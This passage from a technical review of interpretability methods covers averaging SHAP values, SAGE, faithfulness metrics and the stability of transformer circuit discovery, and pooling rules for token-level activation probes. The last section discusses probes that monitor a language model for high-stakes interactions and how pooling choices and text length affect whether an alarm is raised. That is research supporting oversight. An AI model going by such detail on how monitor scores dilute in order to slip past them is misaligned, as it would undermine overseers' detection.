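The extended support contains every combination of the values that the features take separately, including a raised dose in ward B. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the function does not depend on that feature there.

With two features, the proof takes a few lines. Let $g(x_1)$ be the expected output when only $x_1$ is known, $h(x_2)$ the expected output when only $x_2$ is known, and $m$ the mean output. If the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero everywhere on the extended support, then

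$$f(x_1,x_2) = h(x_2) + m - g(x_1)$$

for every combination. Now fix $x_1$ and average both sides over $x_2$. The left side becomes $g(x_1)$ and the right side becomes a constant minus $g(x_1)$, so $g$ must have the same value for every $x_1$. It follows that $f$ depends only on $x_2$. In the hospital, the equation holds for real patients but not for a raised dose in ward B, so the averaging step is not available.

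For more features, the proof splits the SHAP value into $A_i f - B_i f$, where $A_i f$ collects the terms in which feature $i$ is known and $B_i f$ collects those in which it is not. $B_i f$ cannot depend on feature $i$, so if the difference is zero, $A_i f$ cannot depend on it either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then use Lie algebra to show that $A_i$ is invertible and that its inverse maps functions that do not depend on feature $i$ to functions that also do not depend on it. Therefore, $f$ does not depend on feature $i$.

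Real averages are seldom exactly zero, so they also prove an approximate version. Let $\mu^*$ be the distribution in which each feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. If the outputs of $f$ lie between 0 and 1 and the aggregate, computed entirely with $\mu^*$, is at most $\varepsilon$, then some function $g$ that ignores feature $i$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu^*}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big] < d^2\varepsilon.$$

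The bound is informative only when the average is very small. A constant prediction of 0.5 already has a squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound adds nothing unless $\varepsilon$ is below $0.25/d^2$. With ten features, that threshold is 0.0025. An aggregate of 0.0001 would guarantee a mean squared error below 0.01.

In practice, one samples from $\mu^*$ by shuffling each column of the data table independently, then computes SHAP values on the shuffled table and averages their absolute values. In the hospital, a quarter of the shuffled rows pair ward B with a changed dose. The dose has a SHAP value of 2 or −2 in those rows, which raises its aggregate from 0 to 0.5.

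The guarantee also covers KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, which estimates SHAP values by a weighted linear regression on randomly chosen feature sets. For KernelSHAP the bound becomes $d^2(\varepsilon + \eta)$, where $\eta$ is the distance between the aggregate from the sample and its limit with unlimited data. The proof does not require KernelSHAP to be close to the true SHAP values.

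### What shuffling costs

The approximate guarantee covers only the average error on shuffled inputs. If real combinations make up only 1% of the shuffled distribution, a mean squared error just under 0.01 would allow an error close to 1 on every real input. An exact zero on the extended support avoids this problem, because the extended support includes all the real inputs.

Shuffling can also make an irrelevant feature look important. If the hospital model is changed to output 0 in ward A and the dose change in ward B, it outputs 0 for every real patient, so someone interested only in real patients could drop the dose. Ordinary SHAP already gives the dose an aggregate of 0.125, and shuffling doubles it to 0.25. The higher value is useful to someone who worries about unfamiliar inputs, but it gives everyone else a reason to keep a feature that makes no difference.

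Another option is to draw the unknown features conditionally on the known ones, which avoids impossible patients. In the original hospital example, this gives the dose its full effect of 1 or −1 and the ward none. However, conditional distributions are hard to estimate with many features, and the resulting values reflect the information in a feature rather than the model's use of it, which interventional values reflect. Sarpong and Commey note that the two kinds of values agree only if the features are independent. In Frye and colleagues' census model, the interventional values show that the model depends more on marital status than on relationship, a closely related variable. The conditional values of the two are equal because either variable reveals most of what the other does.

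### Signed, absolute and squared averages

Positive and negative effects can also cancel when researchers average signed scores over inputs. For a linear model with weight $w_i$ on feature $i$, the SHAP value is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$. Its signed mean over the population that defines $\mathbb{E}[X_i]$ is zero, however large the weight. In any model, the signed means of all the features add up to zero over that population, because each input's SHAP values add up to the model's output for that input minus the average output. A signed mean is more useful for comparing one group with the whole population. Signed scores can also cancel across token positions.

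Absolute values prevent cancellation between inputs but discard the direction of the effect. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *φ-Table* that the most important feature can have no overall direction. Their example is a model that adds a large multiple of $x_1^2$ to a small multiple of $x_2$, where the features are independent and $x_1$ is symmetric around zero. $x_1$ has the larger mean absolute SHAP value, but its coefficient in a linear summary is zero because high and low values both raise the output.

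Squaring also discards direction, and it gives more weight to large effects. If the features are independent and their effects add up, the mean squared SHAP values sum to the variance of the output, unlike mean absolute values. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) argue for squares on similar grounds in *VARSHAP*. They show that, for a method based on deviations from a local mean, squaring is the only choice that meets their conditions, which include additivity and equal treatment of both signs. The mean square also gives a tighter version of the $d^2\varepsilon$ bound, because the proof first bounds the error by $d^2$ times the mean squared SHAP value. None of these averages would reveal the role of the dose in the hospital data, where the dose's SHAP values are all zero.

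### An effect on 1% of inputs

A feature's average attribution can also be small because the feature affects very few inputs, even if its effect on those is large. Suppose a model predicts a complication from several independent features whose effects on the log-odds add up. A morning appointment, which half the patients have, adds 0.2, and a drug that 1% take adds 4. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, the appointment raises it to 12% and the drug raises it to 86%.

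| | Morning appointment | Rare drug |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value if present | 0.10 | 3.96 |
| SHAP value if absent | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.100 | 0.079 |
| Root mean square | 0.100 | 0.398 |
| Maximum absolute value | 0.10 | 3.96 |

The appointment ranks first by mean absolute value, although the drug has 20 times the effect on those who take it. The drug's root mean square is four times the appointment's. All these figures are correct, and the scale doesn't cause the difference in ranking. The rankings differ because the mean absolute value describes the typical patient, who does not take the drug.

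A random sample of 100 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody who takes the drug. If the same sample also supplies the values for unknown features, the drug's SHAP value is exactly zero for everyone in it. Shuffling the columns does not help, because it only recombines values already in the table.

Averaging within known groups can reveal such effects, but the result depends on the comparison population. Among patients who take the drug, the drug's mean absolute SHAP value is 3.96 when they are compared with all patients and zero when they are compared only with one another. Gajewski and colleagues have the opposite concern, that comparing one patient with the whole dataset may mix other groups' behaviour into that patient's explanation. They vary each input only slightly and measure how much fixing a feature reduces the variance of the output. This describes the model's behaviour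 near that patient, but we would learn little from it about a drug that the patient either takes or does not.

A low average attribution is weak evidence that a feature is harmless to a minority, because some features that matter little to the model overall can still introduce bias. In *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning*, Openja, Laberge and Khomh (2023) assess bias separately from importance. They swap a feature's values, measure how the distribution of predictions shifts, and compare the results with SHAP importance.

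### Averaging the effect on the loss

Signed averages are more useful when the scores measure the model's performance instead of its output. Frye and colleagues average the Shapley values of the probability that the model gives to each person's true class. Summed over features, these averages equal the model's accuracy minus the accuracy it would have without any features, if its answers are drawn at random from its predicted probabilities. Even then, a feature with a small average does not necessarily play a small role. In the census model, sex has a relatively small average if the features can enter in any order, but the largest of all if age, sex, native country and race must come before features they may influence, such as occupation.

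SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced, applies the Shapley formula to the reduction in expected loss:

$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big].$$

Here $Y$ is the true outcome, $\ell$ is the loss, and $f_S$ is the model's expected output given the features in $S$. A feature's SAGE value is the signed mean, over all inputs, of its SHAP values for the loss. Improvements on some inputs can cancel harm on others, which is appropriate for measuring how much the feature helps overall. If a model adds 1 or −1 to its prediction depending on a coin toss, the coin has a mean absolute SHAP value of 1. With squared error, its SAGE value is −1, because the coin raises the mean squared error by 1.

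For an optimal classifier with cross-entropy loss, a feature's SAGE value is a weighted average of the information it adds to each subset of the other features. These terms cannot be negative and so cannot cancel, which means that a feature with a value of zero adds no information in any context. But a feature can have a positive value without being needed. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and only $X_3$ influences the outcome directly. $X_1$ is redundant once $X_3$ is known, but its value is positive because it adds information to subsets without $X_3$. *MinShap* (2026) draws the same distinction between average contribution and redundancy, which has to hold in every context.

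SAGE also requires a choice between real and impossible inputs. It is defined with conditional distributions, so it can credit a feature that the model ignores if that feature correlates with one the model uses. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that most features then count as important. In practice, Covert and colleagues draw unknown features independently of the known ones, which guarantees zero for ignored features but brings back impossible inputs. If the true outcome in the original hospital example is the dose change itself, the model's predictions are perfect on real patients. With squared error, the conditional version gives the dose 0.5 and the ward 0. The version with independent draws gives the dose −0.5 and the ward 1, as if the dose made the predictions worse.

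Covert and colleagues retrained models on random subsets of features from five datasets and checked whether the total importance of each subset predicted the model's performance. SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets and was close to the best on the other two. Its correlations ranged from 0.49 for images of handwritten digits to 0.99 for bank marketing. Scoring features by removing them one at a time did much worse on the digits, with a correlation of −0.45, because neighbouring pixels can replace a missing one. The comparison did not include mean absolute SHAP values, so it does not show how much SAGE improves on them.

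### Adding direction, uncertainty and stability

Kim and colleagues keep the mean absolute SHAP value but add other information to the ranking. Their φ-Table takes the top $k$ features and fits a linear regression to the model's outputs, with all variables standardised. For each feature it lists the SHAP importance beside a signed coefficient and its confidence interval. It also reports two measures for the whole table, fidelity (the share of the variance in the outputs that the regression explains) and stability (how little the coefficients change when the inputs are resampled).

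Random forests trained on seven datasets show why one number is not enough, because an analyst who saw only the SHAP rankings could not have told the following three cases apart. For a power plant's output, every selected feature had a clear direction and fidelity was 0.98. For bicycle rentals, 36% of the selected features had an interval that included zero, and fidelity was only 0.40. For California house prices, the regression explained almost 80% of the variance, but its stability was 0.64, compared with at least 0.89 on the other datasets.

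The intervals treat the selected features as given, so they leave out the uncertainty about which features belong in the top $k$. Features below the cutoff don't appear in the table. In the rare-drug example, a table with room for only one of the two features would list the appointment, although the drug's standardised coefficient would have been four times as large.

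## Experiments on averaging circuit scores over inputs and positions

Circuit discovery relies on average attributions more than a SHAP ranking does. Researchers average the effect of each connection in a model, discard the connections with small averages, and conclude that the rest produce the behaviour they are studying. They can test this by switching off the discarded connections and seeing what the model still does. In experiments since 2024, the choice of average has affected both which circuit researchers find and how well it seems to work.

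### From edge scores to a circuit

As in the year-completion example, researchers patch each edge with its value from a corrupted twin of the prompt and record the change in a metric, such as the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer. They then average each edge's changes over the prompts and keep the edges whose averages are largest in absolute value. Suppose three edges have these effects on two prompts, in logits:

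| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | −1.3 | 0.1 |
| C | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

A two-edge circuit would consist of A and C. B has a larger effect than C on both prompts, but it would be left out because its effects have opposite signs and cancel when averaged, as signed SHAP values can.

To test the circuit, researchers patch all the edges outside it at once and compare the output with the intact model's. The usual measure is faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains. Measuring faithfulness requires a second average over prompts, which can be misleading even when the first is not.

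### Ratio of averages or average of ratios

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The circuit chooses between "John" and "Mary", the same task as in Zhang and Nanda's experiment, called indirect object identification (IOI). Its faithfulness is its logit difference between the two names as a percentage of the full model's. The researchers who found the circuit reported 87%.

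They had averaged the logit differences over all prompts, separately for the circuit and the full model, and then divided one average by the other. Miller and colleagues also computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged the percentages, which gave a much higher result. On a few prompts, the percentage was in the tens of thousands.

Two invented prompts are enough to produce such a gap.

| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
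|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 80% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 300% |
| Ratio of averages | 2.05 | 1.75 | 85% |
| Average of ratios | – | – | 190% |

The circuit is off by 0.8 logits on the first prompt and by only 0.2 on the second, but the second percentage looks far worse because the full model's logit difference between the two names is only 0.1 there. If that difference were 0.001, the second percentage would be 30,000%.

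Write $F_i$ for the full model's difference on prompt $i$ and $C_i$ for the circuit's. Then

$$\frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i F_i} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{C_i}{F_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{F_i}{\sum_j F_j}.$$

The ratio of averages is therefore an average of the percentages, weighted by the full model's logit difference. In the example, prompt 1 has 98% of the weight, compared with 50% in the average of ratios.

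Measurement theory gives no reason to prefer the ratio of averages over the average of ratios, or the reverse. Logit differences have a real zero and the same unit on every prompt, so changing the unit alters neither figure. If each prompt had its own unit, only the average of ratios would be meaningful. For example, multiplying both of prompt 2's values by 100 would raise the ratio of averages from 85% to 237% but leave the average of ratios at 190%. The average of ratios therefore remains meaningful under more changes of scale, but a single prompt on which the model's logit difference is near zero can dominate it.

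The ratio of averages can hide errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A circuit with differences of 6 and 2 on two prompts where the full model has 4 and 4 scores 100%, although it is off by 50% on each. Something like this happens in the IOI circuit. Miller and colleagues found that scores on the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

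Other choices also changed the score. Patching individual edges instead of whole components raised the median well above 100%, and replacing activations with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. If the original researchers had used a different procedure, they might have trusted their circuit less or included different edges.

### Subtracting a baseline

Dividing one score by another is meaningful only if the scale has a true zero. Suppose the metric is the output of an uncalibrated probe, which lies at best on an interval scale, and the full model scores 4 while the circuit scores 3.2. The circuit then recovers 80% of the full model's score. Adding 10 to every output would represent the same facts, but the circuit would then recover 13.2/14, or 94%.

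Subtracting a common baseline from both terms solves this. If $M$ is the metric for the full model, $M_C$ the metric for the circuit, $x$ a prompt and $x'$ its corrupted twin, the corrected faithfulness is

$$\Phi(x) = \frac{M_C(x) - M(x')}{M(x) - M(x')}.$$

Replacing every value $M$ with $rM + s$ leaves $\Phi$ unchanged, because $s$ cancels in each difference and $r$ cancels in the ratio. If the probe's output on the corrupted twin is −1, the circuit recovers 4.2/5, or 84%, both before and after adding 10. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) defines faithfulness this way. Both differences use the same baseline because the circuit and the full model give the same output on the corrupted twin, where patching changes nothing.

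The correction removes only an offset that is the same for the prompt and its corrupted twin. A single logit can shift by a different amount on every input, so it remains unsafe even after subtracting a baseline. For metrics that already have a real zero, subtracting a baseline changes what the score measures. The uncorrected 80% is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that the circuit reproduces, whereas the corrected 84% is the share it reproduces of the change in that preference between the corrupted and original prompts. The two scores agree when the model favours neither answer on the corrupted prompt.

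### Faithfulness on a single prompt

The corrected ratio can still become extremely large, because its denominator is close to zero whenever the full model hardly responds to the corruption. The extreme percentages might instead come from averaging, since a circuit built from average edge scores could fit some prompts well and others badly. Wu and colleagues tested this by finding a separate circuit for each prompt.

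They used subject-verb agreement, in which a model should follow "The books on the table" with a plural verb, and measured how far a circuit's faithfulness was from the ideal value of 1. For one sentence template in GPT-2 small, they gave every prompt its own circuit of about 826 edges. Most circuits came close to the ideal, but on one prompt the distance was about 20. Adding edges did not reliably reduce the distance. For the same prompt, it was 0.27 with 31 edges and about 80 with a larger circuit. Averaging over prompts cannot explain these results, because no other prompt contributed to the circuit.

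The largest distances occurred where the full model's response was close to zero. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model instead tended to be larger on prompts with a stronger response. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the variation largely benign and prefer the ratio of averages. They add that averaging edge scores over prompts, as discovery methods do, amounts to explaining the summed behaviour, so it is consistent to evaluate that behaviour too.

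Division is only part of the explanation. On prompts with a weak response, the edge scores were also spread more evenly, so a circuit of fixed size included a smaller share of the total and really did leave out proportionally more of the computation.

Whether a circuit's average score is the right measure depends on the claim. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on each of 99 prompts and the circuit reproduces it exactly, but on one more prompt the model's difference is 0.1 and the circuit's is −0.1. The ratio of averages is 99.95%, even though the circuit and the model give different answers on the last prompt. That ratio is adequate for a claim about the total logit difference, but the share of prompts on which the two disagree is a better measure for a claim about the model's answers.

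### Finding the circuit again with other prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied the first average, which is used to select edges. They treated an edge's average score as an estimate of its mean effect over all possible prompts for a task, and asked how much the estimate and the resulting circuit depend on the prompts sampled. They used three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version) and three tasks (IOI, subject-verb agreement and the year-completion task).

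Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect over prompts was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They conclude that an edge's importance depends heavily on the prompt and that the approximation adds noise.

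An average can be reliable despite this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean, and if the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10%. But the choice of which edges to keep can still be unreliable when edges near the cutoff have similar averages. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in this analysis, and a circuit may keep only 20. If the 20th edge has an average of 0.50 and the 21st has 0.49, a standard error of 5% is enough to swap their ranks in another sample.

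The approximation can also rank edges in the wrong order on a single prompt. EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching, moves the input from the corrupted to the original prompt in small steps, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in the edge's activation. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an edge's activation changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 in three stages, while the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. The edge's true effect is 2/3, but EAP-IG gives 5/3 × 2/3, or 10/9, and so ranks it above an edge whose true effect and score are both 1. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies the gradient by the change in activation at each step before adding, which gives 2/3. In tests on repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

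To see how this affects the final circuit, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples, which are random draws from the original prompts with replacement, and repeated the whole procedure on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 edges each with an overlap of 0.56 share about 14 edges.

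| Change to the prompts | Mean overlap as reported | Mean over the five combinations with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The reported averages cover different combinations of model and task, because the paraphrases exclude subject-verb agreement. The last column, calculated from the detailed results, uses the same combinations for each average, and the bootstrap circuits look even less stable there. The reported bootstrap average includes a perfect overlap of 1 for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, where the method kept only one edge. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only that one-edge circuit reaches it.

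Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than replacing them did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues also report that the bootstrap circuits disagree with the full model on more prompts (44%, against 30% for new datasets and 15% for paraphrases), and conclude that circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data. But the instruction-tuned Llama's circuits for IOI disagree with the model on 69% of prompts whether or not the original prompts are resampled, and on 22% with new datasets. Resampling therefore did not cause the high error, and the original data must differ from the new datasets in some other way. The overlap of 0.561 is still evidence of instability, but the contrast with 0.790 may have more than one cause.

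### Sum or median

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the method. In their most striking result, for the instruction-tuned Llama on the year task, changing two settings produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with a reference circuit. They aggregated scores with the median instead of the sum, and patched with the corrupted twin's activations instead of average activations. Because both settings changed, the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the median.

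The published circuit sizes make it possible to separate the two. The reference circuit has 28 edges. With sums and the twin's activations, the circuit has 16 edges and its overlap with the reference is 0.571, or 16/28, so all 16 edges belong to the reference. With medians and the twin's activations, the circuit has 10 edges and the overlap is 0.086, or 3/35, so only three edges belong to the reference. Switching from sums to medians therefore replaces most of the circuit even when the activations stay the same, since the two circuits share at most three edges and overlap by at most 3/23, or 0.13.

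The same reasoning gives the overlap between the sum circuit and the median circuit for the other combinations, where at least one of these circuits is identical to the reference.

| Model | Year task | IOI | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | At most 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | – | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 small | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The choice makes no difference in GPT-2 small but a large difference in the Llama models on two of the three tasks. Méloux and colleagues do not specify whether the median runs over prompts, token positions or the entries of an activation, so the reason is unclear. If it runs over positions, taking the median would discard every edge that matters at fewer than half of them. For example, an edge with scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 has a sum of 5 but a median of 0.

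In each of these comparisons, the sum and median circuits disagree with the full model equally often, to the nearest percentage point. For the instruction-tuned Llama on IOI, every circuit tested with the twin's activations has an error of 69%, whether it has 3 edges or 12. At these sizes, the error seems to depend little on which edges a circuit contains, so equal errors are weak evidence that two circuits with different edges work alike.

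### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested more directly whether different circuits carry out different computations. In their copying task, which uses random words, a model receives five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five again, and should then produce the target. The rule never changes, but the words come from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. From each of five models in Pythia, an open family designed for research, they extracted three circuits for each band and three for the mixture, 75 in total.

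They used ACDC, a slower method that removes edges one at a time and remeasures the output each time, instead of ranking all edges by separate scores. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges kept 2% to 15%. Edges with the highest individual scores need not connect to one another, so the top $k$ edges may not form a working circuit.

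Circuits differed a lot within a band and only slightly more between bands, though the gap was statistically reliable in all five models. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the mean overlap between two circuits was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Someone who compared only the edges could have concluded that the models use partly different mechanisms for rare and common words.

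Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested the circuits on other bands. They started from the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the added edges came from and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. The edges that looked specialised for rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Circuits from separate samples of the same band were also interchangeable. Their accuracy on the other sample's test prompts was 99% to 102% of their accuracy on their own.

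A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues checked theirs on small transformers trained to follow two rules. Depending on the first token, the models either copied the answer from the prompt or recalled it from a memorised table. In six of these models, a separate method confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits extracted repeatedly for the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

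Low overlap is therefore compatible with a single mechanism. When several edges can serve the same function, small differences in their average scores determine which ones are kept, so the circuit changes even though the computation stays the same. This makes the instability that Méloux and colleagues found less damaging to claims about what a model computes, but it still weakens claims that a particular edge is necessary or that an omitted edge is irrelevant. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting several circuits and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges shared by all five and the complete circuits.

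Changing the form of a sentence can affect its circuit more than changing the frequency of its words. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups of templates with almost no overlap. In one test, they applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to "The teachers the parent", where the full model gives the right kind of verb 0.12 more probability than the wrong kind. The prompt's own circuit gave a difference of 0.07, but the borrowed circuit gave −0.22, which means it assigned more probability to the wrong kind. The transfer test across frequency bands was systematic, whereas this one used a single pair of prompts chosen to show that such reversals can happen. Circuits from single prompts are also noisy.

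If a model uses different circuits for different templates, averaging scores over the templates can hide the most important edge for each one. Suppose one edge scores 1 on the first template and 0 on the second, a second edge has the reverse, and a third scores 0.6 on both. With equally many prompts from each template, the averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The third edge ranks first overall but second within each template. Wu and colleagues therefore run circuit discovery separately for each template.

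### Cancellation over token positions

An edge's score also varies between token positions in a prompt. The standard practice is to combine these scores into one and keep or remove the edge at every position. Bayat Makou and colleagues follow this practice, so their finding of a shared mechanism does not rule out specialisation by position.

Consider two edges in the year task, with scores at three positions.

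| Edge | Subject | First year | Last token | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.6 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| E | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

E ranks above D by the size of the sum, although D has larger effects at two positions. The sum is still the right score to use if a circuit must keep D at every position or drop it at every position. Scores estimated from gradients add up over positions, so 0.1 is the estimated effect of patching D at all positions together. That effect is small, so the circuit loses little by dropping D everywhere. A circuit that can treat positions separately might keep D at the subject and drop it at the last token, but the sum doesn't show that this would make a difference.

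Summing absolute values prevents the cancellation but accumulates noise. If an edge has no effect at any of 50 positions and each estimate is off by 0.01 in a random direction, the absolute values sum to 0.5, which is more than E's total. The signed errors mostly cancel, and their sum typically has a magnitude of about 0.07.

The position-aware method of Haklay and colleagues avoids the choice by giving an edge a separate score for each role in the sentence. D could then enter the circuit at the subject without being diluted by its effect at the last token. They report a better trade-off between circuit size and faithfulness than earlier methods. The method sums scores over the tokens within a role, so those scores can still cancel. Each edge also needs several scores, which makes random variation more likely to push an edge over the cutoff, and someone has to define roles that are comparable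 across prompts.

Positions also affect the evaluation of a finished circuit. Miller and colleagues tested circuits with each component active either only at its specified positions or at every position. For the IOI circuit, keeping components active at every position consistently lowered faithfulness. A circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions scored low when its components were active only at their specified positions, which suggests that they contribute significantly at positions the original description left out.

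## Experiments on pooling probe scores over token positions

A probe produces one score per token, but someone monitoring a model usually needs a single score for each text to decide whether to raise an alarm, so they have to pool the token scores. Circuit researchers, by contrast, can give a connection a separate score for each position. Several groups have compared pooling rules since 2025, and the best rule has varied with the concept, the length of the text and how they trained the probe.

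### Six pooling rules

Let $h_1, \dots, h_n$ be the internal states at a text's $n$ token positions, and let $s_t = w \cdot h_t + b$ be the probe's score at position $t$. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of turning these states into one score for the text.

| Rule | Score of the text | Where the evidence should lie |
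|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ | Anywhere, if the model carries it forward to the end |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t$ | Spread over much of the text |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | In at least one token |
| Softmax-weighted | $\sum_t a_t s_t$, with $a_t = e^{s_t/\varphi} / \sum_j e^{s_j/\varphi}$ | In the higher-scoring tokens |
| Learned attention | $\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot h_t)$, with $a_t = e^{q \cdot h_t} / \sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}$ | In tokens that a second learned direction can pick out |
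| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=0}^{T-1} s_{i+j}$ | In one passage of about $T$ tokens |

Probing only the last token can work because a model moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted a wrong intermediate result in arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect it. Before the first layer, where a state depends only on its own token, a probe on the last token had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A single layer raised it by between 0.38 and 0.41. But *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that each state holds a compressed and filtered version of the earlier context, so pooling can recover a signal that no single position retains.

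Softmax weighting lies between the mean and the maximum. A large temperature $\varphi$ gives all tokens nearly equal weight, while a small one gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring token. Attention uses one direction, $q$, to weight each token and another, $v$, to score it. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" has a high score, but the probe gives more weight to "research" and "purposes", so it classifies the text as low-stakes.

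The rules also differ in which changes of scale preserve the order of texts. Changing the arbitrary factor or offset of an uncalibrated probe preserves the order under five of the six rules, including attention, whose weights do not depend on $v$ and add up to 1, but can change it under softmax weighting. Suppose one text has token scores of 0, 0 and 6, and another has 3.5, 3.5 and 3.5. At a temperature of 5, which McKenzie and colleagues used, the first text scores 3.74 and the second 3.5. If we divide every token score by 10 and keep the temperature, they score 0.22 and 0.35, so the order reverses. Dividing the temperature by 10 as well would restore it. Curved transformations, such as the conversion from logits to probabilities, can reverse the order of means, and only the last token and the maximum keep the order of texts under them.

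### What length does to a pooled score

If one token scores $s$ and the other $n-1$ tokens score $b$, the mean is

$$\frac{s + (n-1)b}{n} = b + \frac{s-b}{n}.$$

The token's contribution is therefore inversely proportional to the length of the text. With $k$ such tokens, the mean is $b + k(s-b)/n$, so for given $s$ and $b$ it depends on the share of tokens that carry the evidence. If $s$ is 8, $b$ is −2 and the threshold is −1, at least a tenth of the tokens must score 8 for the mean to reach the threshold.

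If one token scores 8, the maximum is 8 at any text length, but the maximum of a harmless text rises with length because more tokens have a chance to score unusually high. The last column below assumes that harmless token scores are independent and normally distributed around −2 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Tokens in the text | Mean, one token at 8 and the rest at −2 | Best rolling mean of 10 tokens, same text | Average maximum of a harmless text |
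|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 100 | −1.9 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | −1.99 | −1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.99999 | −1 | 2.9 |

Real token scores are not independent, so the increase could be slower in practice, or faster if a few tokens have extreme scores. A rolling mean limits both problems. It dilutes a single token's score over the window instead of the whole text, and it averages a harmless token's unusually high score with the ordinary scores around it. However, it also dilutes real evidence that is shorter than the window.

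### Comparisons on short texts

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the internal states of Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes interactions, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's output could have serious consequences. They used about 8,000 synthetic texts of up to roughly 200 words for training, and tested the probes on six other datasets, including real conversations and medical records. They trained a separate probe for each pooling rule, three times with different random seeds.

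Attention, softmax weighting and the mean did best, and differed only slightly. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 0.95, but softmax weighting was slightly ahead on the test data, and the mean was strongest when there were few training examples. Using only the last token consistently did poorly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation, which favours rules that use every token. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means did almost as well as the best rules on one dataset of doctor-patient conversations, perhaps because particular words reveal the stakes there.

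Bajwa and Poesio found a similar order for high stakes on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but not for the other behaviours they studied. On real conversations unlike the training data, their logistic-regression probe had an AUROC of 0.774 with the mean and 0.755 with attention. Their two last-token probes had AUROCs of 0.687 and 0.686.

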